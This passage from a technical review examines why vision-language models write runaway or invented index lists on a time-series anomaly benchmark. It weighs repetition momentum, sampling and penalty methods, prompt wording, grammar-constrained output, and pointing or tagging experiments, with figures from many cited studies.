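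These scores are far below the near-perfect ones for coloured cells and stones. They suggest that the models had only rough information about the right selection when they started to answer, so expressing it better would not have been enough to produce a correct list. The models may still look up the details as they write each entry, which a probe at the start of the answer would not detect.

A faulty readout accounts for short, plausible lists more easily than for runaway ones. It can explain why a model that has registered a square wave in panel 8 writes "9", or why it falls back on a familiar answer. But the familiar answers in Pang and colleagues' experiment were single numbers or nothing, and a faulty readout doesn't obviously explain why a model would keep writing after 35.

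## The view that the list continues by its own momentum

A list can keep growing because of what it already contains. After "[0, 1, 2, 3", the obvious next number is 4, and each further entry strengthens the pattern. On this view, the figure influences at most the first few entries, and the model then continues its own text.

Poor vision or a faulty readout could start such a list, but it can continue without either. Much of the evidence comes from text-only models, in which researchers have studied endless repetition for years.

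### How repetition reinforces itself

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, trace this research to Holtzman and colleagues, who documented in 2020 how language models repeat themselves when software keeps choosing the most likely continuation. In 2022, Xu and colleagues measured a "self-reinforcement effect", in which a model becomes more likely to repeat a sentence the more often that sentence has already appeared.

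Researchers usually attribute the copying to induction heads, parts of the network that look for an earlier occurrence of the current tokens and favour whatever came next. A loop then develops in four steps:

1. The model writes a phrase and, for whatever reason, begins it a second time.
2. The induction heads find the first copy and raise the probability of the token that followed.
3. The model completes the second copy, so there are now two examples to copy from.
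4. Every further copy adds another example, and a different continuation becomes less likely.

Chen and Wang measured this in eleven text models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated ordinary sentences up to 200 times and recorded the probability *q* that the model gave to the next token of the loop, expressed as log-odds, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). The log-odds rose steeply over the first few repetitions and then, in most models, kept rising slowly. After 200 repetitions, the typical value ranged from 6 for Llama 3.2 3B to 18 for Gemma 2 9B. At 6, the model has about a 1 in 400 chance of writing a different token, and at 18 about 1 in 66 million.

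But a sentence has many tokens, and one uncertain token is enough to break the loop. The typical chance of leaving the loop during the next repetition was still about 10% for Llama 3.2 3B, but only about 1 in 6,300 for Qwen3-8B.

Starting a loop and staying in it are separate problems. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, put an upper limit on the probability that a text becomes repetitive:

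P(repetitive text) ≤ *R* × *ρ*^*ℓ*

*R* is the risk of entering a loop, *ρ* is the highest probability of staying in it for one more step, and *ℓ* is the number of steps after which the text counts as repetitive. Small changes in *ρ* have a large effect on *ρ*^*ℓ*. If *ℓ* is 100, *ρ*^*ℓ* is 37% when *ρ* is 0.99 but 0.6% when *ρ* is 0.95.

Changing the first two tokens of a loop often prevents it. Lee and colleagues had a Llama model write 1,000 continuations of encyclopedia text, found where each loop began, and replaced its first two tokens with other likely ones. When the software always picked the most probable token, the share of repetitive texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8%. With random sampling, it fell from 5.9% to 0.7%.

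Models seem especially prone to looping when they output numbers. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that loops of digits occur in every type of model tested, typically as orderly cycles, while loops of whole statements occur mainly in models that reason before they answer. In *LoopGuard* (2026), models that were asked to extract names and other entities from long documents as JSON looped by duplicating fields or repeating fragments. The researchers attribute these loops to feedback from the model's cache, which stores calculations for earlier tokens so the model can reuse them at every step.

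Rising certainty does not cause every kind of repetition. Zhao and colleagues studied diffusion models that describe photographs, and found that a technique for speeding up generation caused heavy repetition. In those cases, uncertainty stayed unusually high in the models' deeper layers, where it normally falls. The finding may not apply to the VLMs that produced the invented index lists, because diffusion models generate text differently.

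### When a loop locks

The sampling method can make a very likely repetition certain. Many systems use top-*p* sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced in the same paper that documented the repetition problem. It keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set threshold and discards the rest. If the threshold is 0.9 and one token has a probability of 0.9 or more, only that token is left, which Chen and Wang call a lock.

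A sentence locks only when all its tokens reach the threshold. Half of the sentences had locked after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model. By the end of the test, 71% to 100% of the repeated passages had locked with top-*p* sampling, and none had locked without it.

A lower temperature makes locking easier. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before top-*p*, a probability of 0.82 is enough to guarantee a lock. At 0.4, the temperature in the anomaly benchmark, the threshold falls to 0.71, but this matters only if the benchmark's software also used top-*p*. At a temperature of 0, the loop locks as soon as its next token is the most probable one at every step.

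A loop can reach the output limit without locking, because a tiny chance of leaving at each step is unlikely to end it within a few thousand steps. Chen and Wang had Qwen3-4B write 360 answers of up to 3,000 tokens in formats such as JSON, tables and lists. With the developers' recommended settings, 59 answers looped to the limit. At the same temperature of 0.6 but with no tokens discarded, 53 still did.

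### Repeating and counting upward

The list "7, 7, 7" is a verbatim loop, in which the model repeats the same tokens. The list "41, 42, 43" also follows a pattern, but every entry is new. Copying cannot produce "44" if that number has not appeared before, so the model has to apply a rule, which it could have learned from the many numbered lists in its training text.

Chen and Wang used exact copies, as did Lee and colleagues, so their measurements of rising probability apply directly only to verbatim loops. It is reasonable to expect a similar rise when a model counts, because a longer run leaves less doubt about the rule, but these experiments do not test that.

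The two patterns may also end differently, because a verbatim loop has no natural stopping point, while people often count to a round number such as 100 or 1,000. LLaVA-NeXT-8B's two printed lists end just below 1,000, so they look more like such counts than verbatim loops.

### How repetition penalties act on the two lists

The difference matters because most safeguards look for repetition. No-repeat *n*-gram blocking stops the model from writing any sequence of *n* tokens twice. If *n* is 4 and each number and each comma is one token, then after "7, 7, 7" another comma would complete a second copy of "7, 7,", so the model has to write something else, such as a closing bracket. The rule has no effect on "41, 42, 43" because no sequence of four tokens occurs twice.

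If the model instead writes each digit and each space as a separate token, a list that starts from 0 cannot continue from 10 to 11. That step would repeat four tokens from the "0, 1" at the start of the list: "0", a comma, a space and "1". The rule would block the step even if panels 0, 1, 10 and 11 all belonged in the list.

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is a gentler method. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, describe how it compares the end of the text with everything before it. If the last few tokens have appeared earlier, DRY lowers the score of the token that came next on that occasion. The penalty is

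*λb*^(*m* − *a*)

where *m* is the number of matching tokens and *a* is the shortest match that DRY penalises. The usual settings are *λ* = 0.8, *b* = 1.75 and *a* = 2. For "7, 7, 7", with two tokens per entry, the penalty on the next 7 grows quickly:

| Copies of "7," so far | Matching tokens | Penalty |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 23.0 |

If no other token carries a penalty, the penalty lowers the log-odds by exactly these amounts. After five copies, it would exceed even the log-odds of 18 that Gemma 2 9B reached after 200 repetitions.

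DRY does not penalise "41, 42, 43" when each number is one token, because 43 has not yet appeared. When the model writes separate digits, DRY slightly favours the count. After "41, 42, 4", the last three tokens (a comma, a space and "4") have already appeared, followed by "1" and by "2", so DRY penalises those digits but not "3".

The frequency penalty, a common control, does act on upward counting. It lowers a token's score each time that token appears, and every list repeats its commas. With a penalty of 0.5 per use, the comma after the 36th entry has lost 17.5 points, while the closing bracket has lost none. But the penalty would also cut short a correct list or transcription of the same length. In Chen and Wang's tests, a frequency penalty of 0.1 reduced the share of requested items that Llama 3.1 8B produced from 66.1% to 43.3%.

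### What DRY misses

DRY has to allow some repetition because formatting repeats by design. It therefore stops comparing whenever it reaches a newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. These "sequence breakers" also limit the penalty. If the longest stretch without a breaker in a loop has *g* tokens, the penalty cannot exceed *λb*^(*g* − 1 − *a*), however often the loop repeats.

To test this limit, Chen and Wang inserted colons into repeated sentences at different intervals. With six tokens between breakers, the maximum penalty is 4.3, and 61% of the locked passages stayed locked. With eight tokens, the maximum penalty is 13.1, and only 0.2% stayed locked. When the models wrote freely, all 199 loops that occurred despite DRY had seven or fewer tokens between breakers.

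Whether DRY can stop a repeating index list therefore depends on the list's layout. It can stop "7, 7, 7" on a single line. If the model writes each 7 on its own line, the longest stretch without a breaker is one token, so the penalty is always zero. Short JSON records such as "panel: 7", with a colon and quotation marks in each, would have much the same problem.

Chen and Wang propose a penalty that ignores breakers and counts how often the same token has followed the same 24 tokens. In 1,800 structured answers from five models, adding it to DRY reduced loops from 167 to 34 and the number that reached the output limit from 150 to zero. The penalty would not catch a list that counts upward, because the previous 24 tokens are never the same twice.

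These penalties can also damage good answers. When told to repeat text exactly, such as by copying a sentence five times, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B succeeded more than 90% of the time without DRY and about 10% of the time with it. DRY could similarly harm a correct transcription of a grid with long runs of one colour. Chen and Wang also found that DRY lowered both models' accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Weidmann and colleagues found no measurable loss on one of the same mathematics tests, but they used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

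### Loops in transcribed documents

Cardoso and colleagues measured how often VLMs loop when transcribing document images, using 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese that included printed, handwritten and legal texts. They counted an answer as degenerate if it reached the 8,192-token limit and contained repeated passages. A list that counted upward might not meet the repetition condition.

One of the looping transcriptions comes from a table of bacterial strains and antibiotics. The model wrote eight to ten numbers in each of the first seven rows. In the eighth, it began to alternate between 2 and 1 and never stopped, producing hundreds of numbers. Each number would be believable on its own as a count of strains.

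Cardoso and colleagues trained five models in two stages, first on correct transcriptions and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which presents a better and a worse answer for the same page and trains the model to favour the better one. They included looping transcriptions among the worse answers wherever possible.

| Model | Original | After the first stage | After DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
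| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.40% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 0.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 1.61% | 1.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% | 1.41% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.96% | 16.13% | 4.03% |

(For olmOCR after DPO, another table in the paper gives 0.60%.)

Some of these differences involve only a few pages. Nanonets went from eight looping pages to one after DPO, and olmOCR went from five to two or three. Gemma's drop from 80 pages to 20 is much less likely to be due to chance.

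DPO reduced looping without making the models much better at reading. Nanonets' transcription score rose only from 0.917 to 0.921 (out of 1), and Qwen2.5-VL-3B's fell from 0.819 to 0.793 even though its loops more than halved. A model's tendency to loop therefore seems partly separate from its ability to read the page.

Compressing the models provides stronger evidence. Cardoso and colleagues stored the weights of the trained Nanonets model in 4 bits each but left the vision encoder and the output layer at full precision. The share of looping pages rose from 0.20% to 11.09%, or from one page to 55. The pages and the encoder were the same, so the extra loops must have come from compressing the language model. The effect was much smaller for olmOCR, whose rate rose from 0.40% to 1.61%.

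LLaVA-NeXT-8B also ran with 4-bit weights in the anomaly benchmark, so compression may have contributed to its runaway lists. Other models and compression methods may behave differently.

### Prompts that add objects

Text can override an image even when the model has counted the objects in it correctly. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which three models with about 7 billion parameters each first counted the objects in photographs. For each photograph a model counted correctly, the researchers then asked that model to describe one to five more objects than there were, for example "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image" for a picture of three.

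With two to four real objects, the models' answers followed the false number in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was too high by only one. With more than four objects, they did so in up to 80% to 90% of cases, and the size of the exaggeration hardly mattered. The models often described the nonexistent objects in detail, and one described 59 cats in a picture of nine.

The models' first answers were also less certain for the larger counts, even though they were correct. Text may therefore have more influence when the visual evidence is weak, in which case poor vision would strengthen the effect of momentum.

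The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are small units that pass information from some tokens to others. They disabled heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with an average, and then disabled the three or ten most influential heads together.

| Model | Heads disabled | Gave the prompt's number, before → after | Gave the true number, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
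| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 10 | 42.6% → 1.4% | 45.7% → 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3 | 56.5% → 3.2% | 37.7% → 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 10 | 64.1% → 10.2% | 30.5% → 70.9% |

Disabling the same number of random heads from the same layers had little effect. The models evidently still had access to the correct count, and a few heads had allowed the prompt to override it. The same two heads were the most influential in both LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, which use different vision encoders but the same language model. This suggests that the fault lies in the language model.

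The false number in this experiment came from the user, so the experiment does not show a list continuing by itself. With the heads disabled, the models could still repeat a sentence on request in 96% to 100% of cases, so these heads do not seem to be responsible for copying in general. Different heads could well sustain a verbatim loop.

### Familiar patterns that override the count

Patterns in the image can have a similar effect. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, altered familiar pictures, for instance by giving a dog a fifth leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, correctly answered every question about the original pictures. They averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones, and 75.70% of their answers matched what the picture would normally show.

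A probe trained on the vision encoders' vectors was 95.26% accurate on the leg-counting task, so the vectors contained information about the changes. Probes have weaknesses, but this result makes poor vision a less likely explanation for the models' average accuracy of 2.12% on the altered animals.

One part of the test is much like searching for an odd panel. Vo and colleagues drew grids of 6 × 6 to 12 × 12 cells containing circles or tally marks. The number of marks rose regularly from the edge of the grid to the centre, except in one cell. When asked how many marks that cell contained, the models gave the correct number in 22.44% of answers and the number that would have fitted the pattern in 43.45%. The models could not have remembered the answer from their training because the grids were new, so they must have inferred the pattern from the image and applied it to the cell that broke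 it.

Removing the background or the surrounding pattern raised average accuracy across all tasks from 17.05% to 38.14%. This supports the idea that the context misled the models, though isolating an object can also make it easier to see.

As reasoning got longer, accuracy rose to about 40% on a subset of the questions and then declined. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5 and Grok-4, which showed the same kind of bias.

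A model that completes a visual pattern, treating every panel as if it looked like its neighbours, will miss the square wave and produce an index list that is too short, while a model that continues the text pattern of its own numbers will produce one that is too long. The results of Vo and colleagues support the broader claim that models complete patterns even when the evidence contradicts them, but they do not explain a count to 997.

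### Why a list might contain an ellipsis

People rarely write out a long regular sequence in full. A mathematician writes "1, 2, 3, ..., *n*", and a programming manual may show the first few lines of output and then three dots. A model trained to predict such text should learn that "..." is a plausible continuation once a pattern is clear.

The model can write an ellipsis after any entry, so the chance that a list contains one grows with its length. If the probability were 2% after each entry, a list would have a 64% chance of containing an ellipsis by its 50th entry. By convention, a final term follows the ellipsis. If the model has the correct count of 36 panels, it can write 35, counting from 0. Without that count, it may write an ending that is common in text, such as 99 or 999.

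This view would fit LLaVA-NeXT-8B's two printed lists if the model wrote the dots itself. But it is a conjecture, and the studies of loops don't help test it because they measure repetition. An answer such as "[0, 1, 2, ..., 35]" is short and repeats nothing, so neither Chen and Wang nor Cardoso and colleagues would count it as a loop.

The conjecture predicts that dots will appear after regular sequences such as "0, 1, 2" and almost never after irregular ones such as "8, 21", which leave the reader no way to fill in the gap.

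### Why some lists start and others stop

Momentum can explain why a list runs on, but not why other models stop correctly on the same prompt. To have an even chance of counting from 0 to 997, a model must assign the closing bracket an average probability of no more than 0.07% across the 997 commas. To answer "[8, 21]", it must assign the bracket a higher probability than another comma after two entries.

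In the anomaly benchmark, Gemini-1.5-Pro's lists were probably about the right length even with 36 panels, a setting in which LLaVA-NeXT-8B sometimes counted into the hundreds. This view can explain the difference only if some models also give more weight to the image or are better at estimating how long such an answer should be.

Size may be part of the reason. On one set of prompts, Chen and Wang found loops in 15.6% of answers from Qwen3-4B and 4.5% of answers from the much larger Qwen3.6-35B. Training matters too. After DPO, the 3-billion-parameter Nanonets model looped on only one page in 496.

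The view also does not explain how the pattern starts. A correct list seldom follows a pattern. Of the 7,140 ways to choose three panels out of 36, only 34 give consecutive panels. Counting any even spacing as a pattern raises the number only to 306, or about 4%. A model that had found the odd panels would therefore usually begin with an irregular list with no obvious next number.

The first few entries have to come from something else. They could come from a misreading of the figure or a habit of counting from 0 when the image gives no clear answer. They could also come from the prompt, since LLaVA-NeXT-8B's list in steps of three begins with the sample answer.

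## The view that the prompt and the answer format cause the failure

If the wording of a question can start an invented list, some of the failures on record may be partly failures of the test.

The anomaly benchmark paper *Can Multimodal LLMs Perform Time Series Anomaly Detection?* attributes the failure to the input, but its explanation differs between versions. The first version argues that small models fail to understand the multi-panel prompt, while the 2026 version attributes the failure to long text input.

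### Long text or a confusing prompt?

The 2026 explanation is based on the number of hallucinations per 100 samples. A figure with several panels becomes very long when written as text, with up to 20 series of 200 values each, or 4,000 numbers. All six models hallucinated more when given text and an image together than when given the image alone. The count rose from 0 to 100 for Gemini-1.5-Flash and from 0 to 9.7 for Qwen2-VL-72B, the least affected model.

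An earlier study also found that models do worse with long text. Zhou and Yu (2024), in *Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?*, shortened series from 1,000 values to 300 before giving them to four models as text. The models detected anomalies better in the shorter series, even though the shortening removed some detail.

But length can't be the only cause. Text with an image is a longer input than the text alone, yet five of the six models had a lower count with both, and the sixth had the same count. The content of the text may also matter, because thousands of numbers in a row could prompt a model to write more numbers.

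Long text also can't explain the failures when models received only images and a prompt of about 90 words. LLaVA-NeXT-8B still failed about 76% of the time, and LLaVA-NeXT-72B about 22%.

The 2025 explanation covers LLaVA-NeXT-8B, but Qwen2-VL-7B is slightly smaller and had a count of 0 on images. The larger models differ just as much. On text alone, LLaVA-NeXT-72B had a count of 98.3 and Qwen2-VL-72B had a count of 13.3. The model family seems to matter more than size here, although the LLaVA models also ran with compressed weights.

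Qwen2-VL-7B's count of 0 doesn't show that it understood the task either, because most of the panels it listed were wrong. It may have understood what an answer should look like but been unable to find the odd panels.

### The wording of the prompt

The multi-panel prompt is hard to follow in places. It uses "time series" six times, twice to mean the whole figure and four times to mean single panels. It never mentions rows or columns.

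The numbering rule may be a bigger problem. The prompt says that "the ID of each subimage increases by 1, starting from 0", then "List one by one in a list". A model could treat these two sentences as an instruction to write 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The prompt gives no highest number, so nothing in it would stop such a list at 35. This is a guess, but it fits LLaVA-NeXT-8B's list from 0 to 997.

The sample answer, "[0, 2, 5]", is a rising list of real panel numbers, so a model can copy or extend it. Zhou and Yu's prompt has similar wording and also gives no highest index, but when it includes no worked example, it shows the format with placeholders instead of real numbers. This makes copying easier to spot, because a model that copies "[0, 2, 5]" seems to have found three unusual panels.

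In *How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2025) used a much more restrictive prompt. To have VLMs locate buttons and other elements in screenshots, they laid an 8 × 8 grid over each screenshot and printed a number in every cell. The prompt requires exactly four numbers, for the leftmost, topmost, rightmost and bottommost cells that contain the element, and specifies that they "should be between 0 and 63". The sample answer, "[3, 3, 4, 9]", has a repeated number and no regular step, so it gives the model no counting pattern to copy.

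With this method, the share of correct clicks on one set of screenshots rose from 15.6% to 92.9% for Gemini-3.1-Pro and from 5.0% to 22.1% for the much smaller Gemma-3-4B. The stated range can explain only part of these gains, because the models could also read the cell numbers directly from the image and got a second, magnified view before giving a final answer.

### A prompt that states the range

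Niu, Habault and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-Modal LLMs for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, tested a stricter prompt on twelve models. They started from Zhou and Yu's template and made three main changes:

- They stated that the indices run from 0 to *L* − 1, where *L* is the length of the series.
- They specified that the end of each range is exclusive, meaning that it is the first index after the anomaly.
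- They told the models to follow an output template strictly and to add no explanation.

They also gave a maximum number of anomalous ranges. Each input was a single series of 100 or 1,000 values, and the models had to list ranges of time steps, not panel numbers.

Some models, mainly GPT-4o, both Llama-3.2 models and Ovis2-8B, still gave indices beyond the end of the series. Some also hit the output limit, mostly Llama-3.2 and Gemini-2.0 models on the longer series. Stating the range is therefore not enough to prevent either failure. It may make them rarer, but Niu and colleagues did not run the old prompt on the same series for comparison.

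According to Niu and colleagues, the answers that hit the limit listed every anomalous step separately instead of giving ranges. An anomaly that lasts 100 steps takes one entry as a range but 100 entries as single steps, so even a correct list with no invented entries can hit the limit.

The output template uses several ellipses as placeholders, which could have encouraged models to answer with ellipses. Niu and colleagues describe five kinds of formatting error, but none of them is a copied ellipsis.

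The next table shows how well five of the models identified the anomalous time steps, as F1 in per cent.

| Model | Text, 100 values | Both, 100 values | Image, 100 values | Text, 1,000 values | Both, 1,000 values | Image, 1,000 values |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini-2.0-flash-lite | 24.8 | 40.6 | 42.9 | 4.9 | 21.7 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o | 29.3 | 32.1 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 16.8 | 22.4 | 23.1 | 4.3 | 12.3 | 13.2 |
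| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.3 | 31.7 | 33.4 | 0.8 | 13.5 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Nine of the twelve models did better with images than with text at both lengths. With 1,000 values, adding the text to the image lowered the F1 of nine models, which fits the view that long text hurts performance. With 100 values, though, adding the text raised GPT-4o's F1 from 8.6% to 32.1%, so short text can help.

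### Forcing the answer into a format

A prompt can only ask for a format, but software can enforce one. *ExtractBench* (2026) describes how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do this. The user supplies a schema, a formal description of the answer, and the provider converts it into a grammar that determines which tokens may come next at each step. If *A* is the set of permitted tokens, the software replaces the model's probability P(*t*) for each token *t* with

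P′(*t*) = P(*t*) / Σ P(*u*) if *t* is in *A*, and 0 otherwise

where the sum covers every token *u* in *A*. The model's preferences among the permitted tokens stay the same, and everything else becomes impossible.

For the 36-panel figure, the rules could require an opening bracket, then whole numbers from 0 to 35 with commas between them, then a closing bracket. They could also cap the list at 36 entries. Preventing duplicates is harder, because the grammar would have to keep track of which panels the list already contains, and there are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, possible sets. If each number has to be higher than the one before, the grammar only needs to track the last number. (Each provider supports only part of the standard schema language, so a separate program may have to check some of these rules afterwards.)

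These rules would prevent any model from counting to 997, but a list can satisfy all of them and still be wrong. If panels 8 and 21 are the odd ones, the grammar also accepts "[9, 22]", the copied sample "[0, 2, 5]" and the full list from 0 to 35. A model that tends to keep counting would probably produce the full list, because the grammar would stop it only after panel 35.

Constraints can hide an error. Suppose a model writes one digit at a time and would have answered "[2, 400]" without the grammar. After the 4, the grammar allows no further digit, because 40 exceeds the number of panels. The model has to write a comma or a bracket, and the answer may become "[2, 4]". A check against the number of panels could have caught the 400, but it would miss the 4 because panel 4 exists.

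Tests on text confirm that a valid format is weak evidence of accuracy. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents and meetings and returning them in a set format. All the models worked from written transcripts, so poor vision could not have caused their errors. GPT-5.4's answers matched the format 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were right, and 46.9% of its answers were right in every detail.

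Enforcing the schema helps mainly when a model has trouble with the format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) covers a test of whether models call the right software function with the right inputs. Constraints raised the share of Qwen3-8B's calls with a valid format by 15.5 percentage points and the share of correct calls by 5.5 points. The Llama and Mistral models already produced a valid format, and their accuracy did not change. *ExtractBench* warns that constraints can also make extraction less accurate, even when the output is valid.

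### Valid at every step and still endless

A grammar normally ensures only that the text so far could still become a valid answer, not that the answer will end. JSON, for instance, allows any number of spaces between entries, so a model can write "[8," and then spaces until it reaches the output limit without breaking a rule.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026; not the team behind Grid2Matrix) found this kind of failure in diffusion language models in *Lookahead-Then-Verify*. Their method checks each proposed token against a grammar and rejects it if the method can't find a valid way to continue. With LLaDA-8B, it raised the share of valid JSON answers from 85.4% to 99.5%, but the share of correct answers only from 46.9% to 55.0%.

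The researchers then examined all the remaining invalid outputs in their experiments, which also covered code and chemical formulas. Every one had reached the maximum length of 256 tokens. The researchers blame repetition, such as endless spaces or line breaks. But some of the outputs may have been too long for the limit even without repetition, because the researchers also note that 256 tokens was sometimes too few for a Java program.

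This result for diffusion models may not carry over directly to the VLMs that produced the invented index lists, but the grammar has the same gap for both. To close it, the rules have to limit the number of entries and the spaces between them.

### How much of the failure belongs to the question

*The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of structured output from small models, treats measured behaviour as the combined result of the model, the prompt, the decoding method, the schema and the validation program. The hallucination counts in the anomaly benchmark also depend on this combination. They were measured with one prompt, and better wording might have lowered them.

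In some cases, the prompt causes part of an error. If a model copies "[0, 2, 5]" from the prompt when answering about a four-panel figure, the out-of-range index came from the prompt. Niu and colleagues' stricter prompt also has a small flaw. It states that the indices of 100 values stop at 99, but if an anomaly covers the last ten values, the correct exclusive end is 100. A program that enforced the stated range would reject the correct answer.

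But the prompt and the required answer format can't explain differences between figures for which both were identical. With 36 panels, Gemini-1.5-Pro's F1 was about twice as high for random walks as for triangle waves. That difference must have come from how the model handled the images.

The prompt alone also cannot explain why models fail in opposite ways. Niu and colleagues gave all twelve models the same instructions. On the short series, Llama-3.2-11B reported an anomaly every time, although 27% of the series had none. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, when it received images, reported an anomaly in only about 1% of the series that had one. Both models almost always followed the required format.

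## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

An experiment can separate the four views only where they predict different results. Splitting a large figure separates them poorly because it both enlarges the panels and shortens the lists. Probes show what information the vectors contain, but not whether the model can use it. A grammar that blocks out-of-range numbers doesn't show why the model would otherwise produce them.

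Researchers have learned more by changing how a model works through the items. They have made it point to each item, let it mark the image as it counts, or given it a separate detector's results. They have also removed the image to see whether the answers change.

### Pointing to each item

If a model cannot see the items, the points it gives for them should be in the wrong places. If only the readout is faulty, the points may be right even when the model's total is wrong. If the model keeps listing out of momentum, it should continue a list of points past the last item as easily as a list of numbers. If the answer format causes the errors, asking for points should change the results without any training.

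Alghisi and colleagues tested pointing on images of coloured shapes on a black background. Each shape sat in a cell of an invisible 9 × 9 grid, and the trained models gave its row and column, counted from 0. These coordinates are close to an index list, since a shape at (2, 3) would be in panel 9 × 2 + 3 = 21.

The researchers trained one copy of each model to give only the total and another to write the coordinates first, as with Qwen2.5-VL 7B earlier. Both copies were trained on the same images of one to nine shapes. The researchers also tried several prompts on the models without this training, including one that asked for a numbered list with a short description of each object. The table gives the percentage of correct totals for images with 10 to 18 shapes.

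| Model | Untrained, total only | Untrained, list first | Untrained, points first | Trained, total only | Trained, points first | Trained, program counts the points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 20.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 30.9 | 19.4 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 23.4 | 6.4 | 14.0 | 32.0 | 46.2 | 95.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 19.2 | 2.8 | 9.3 | 30.2 | 72.2 | 92.2 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 46.8 | 13.3 | 24.4 | 45.5 | 97.3 | 97.9 |

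Without training, all four models did worse when they listed or pointed to items. A newer model, Gemma 4 E4B, gained 0.4 percentage points from listing and lost about six from pointing. Changing the answer format is therefore not enough by itself.

After training, the points had an F1 of 94.5% to 99.9%, and the whole set was correct for 76% to 98% of the images. But Qwen2.5-VL 3B gave a total that matched the number of its own points only 21% of the time. For index lists, the accuracy of the points matters more than the faulty totals, because it shows that these models can learn to write out up to 18 positions correctly.

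The training also adjusted the vision encoder, so it may have improved how the models encoded the images. But the copies trained to give only totals had the same images and the same adjustable parts, and they did much worse. Learning to write down positions caused this gap, either by improving the readout or by giving the encoder more detailed feedback.

Another version of the experiment supports the momentum view. The researchers trained copies to write an "X" for each shape instead of its coordinates. These copies were more than 97% accurate with up to nine shapes, but with 10 to 18, Qwen2.5-VL 7B's accuracy fell to about 3.5%, and it tended to write one X after another without giving a usable answer. A row of Xs doesn't record which shapes the model has already listed. A list that begins "0, 1, 2, 3" has a similar weakness, because each number follows from the last regardless of what the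 panels show.

Pointing worked less well on photographs of household objects, some of them stacked or partly hidden. With 11 to 20 objects, a program that counted the trained models' points got the right total for only 16% to 34% of the photographs. That was still better than the 2% to 19% for models trained to give only the total. Poor vision probably matters more in these cluttered scenes, though the models also had far fewer original photographs to learn from.

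*Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) reports that models do better on counting tests when they mark objects with points rather than boxes, probably because counting requires telling objects apart but not finding their edges.

### Marking the image

People often tick off items as they count to keep their place. A similar record should help a model that detects the items but loses track of which ones it has counted. It should not help a model that detects them poorly, because the marks will be in the wrong places.

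Jia and colleagues gave nine models simple tools for this purpose. A model could place the numbered tags described earlier, enlarge part of the image, grey out objects it had counted or add a coordinate grid. The tools could not recognise anything, so the model still had to find every object. It saw the marked image after each step and could normally make up to six tool calls.

To classify the errors, the researchers used five principles of counting that Gelman and Gallistel described in their 1978 book on how children understand number:

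- **One-to-one correspondence:** Each object gets exactly one tag. Omissions, duplicates and phantoms all break this principle.
- **Stable order:** The number words always come in the same order. The software numbered the tags, so the models could not get this wrong.
- **Cardinality:** The last number is the total. A model breaks this principle if its answer differs from the number of tags.
- **Abstraction:** The same procedure works for any kind of object. The researchers tested this with mixed shapes and colours.
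- **Order irrelevance:** The total is the same wherever the count begins. The researchers had models start from the top left and then from the bottom right.

A program paired tags with objects to minimize the total distance between them. It rejected any pair farther apart than a limit that depended on the spacing of the objects.

The most striking success came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a mid-range model. It first answered 56 for a picture of 50 dots. With the tools, it tagged 21 dots, then the remaining 29, and answered 50. Every tag was on a dot. This was only one case, and the model was not reliable with that many dots. The largest number of dots it counted correctly at least 80% of the time was 7 without tags and 20 with them.

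Most models did not benefit. In the table, accuracy covers only dot images, while the other columns also include photographs. Pointing error is the typical distance between a correctly placed tag and its object, in thousandths of the image's shorter side.

| Model | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with tags | Pointing error | Omissions per 100 objects | Phantoms per 100 objects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
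| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 94% | 1.6 | 14.5 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36% | 50% | 5.1 | 27.6 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48% | 36% | 8.7 | 30.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52% | 38% | 11.9 | 46.6 | 45.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 62% | 33.9 | 78.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48% | 18% | 40.4 | 79.4 | 31.9 |

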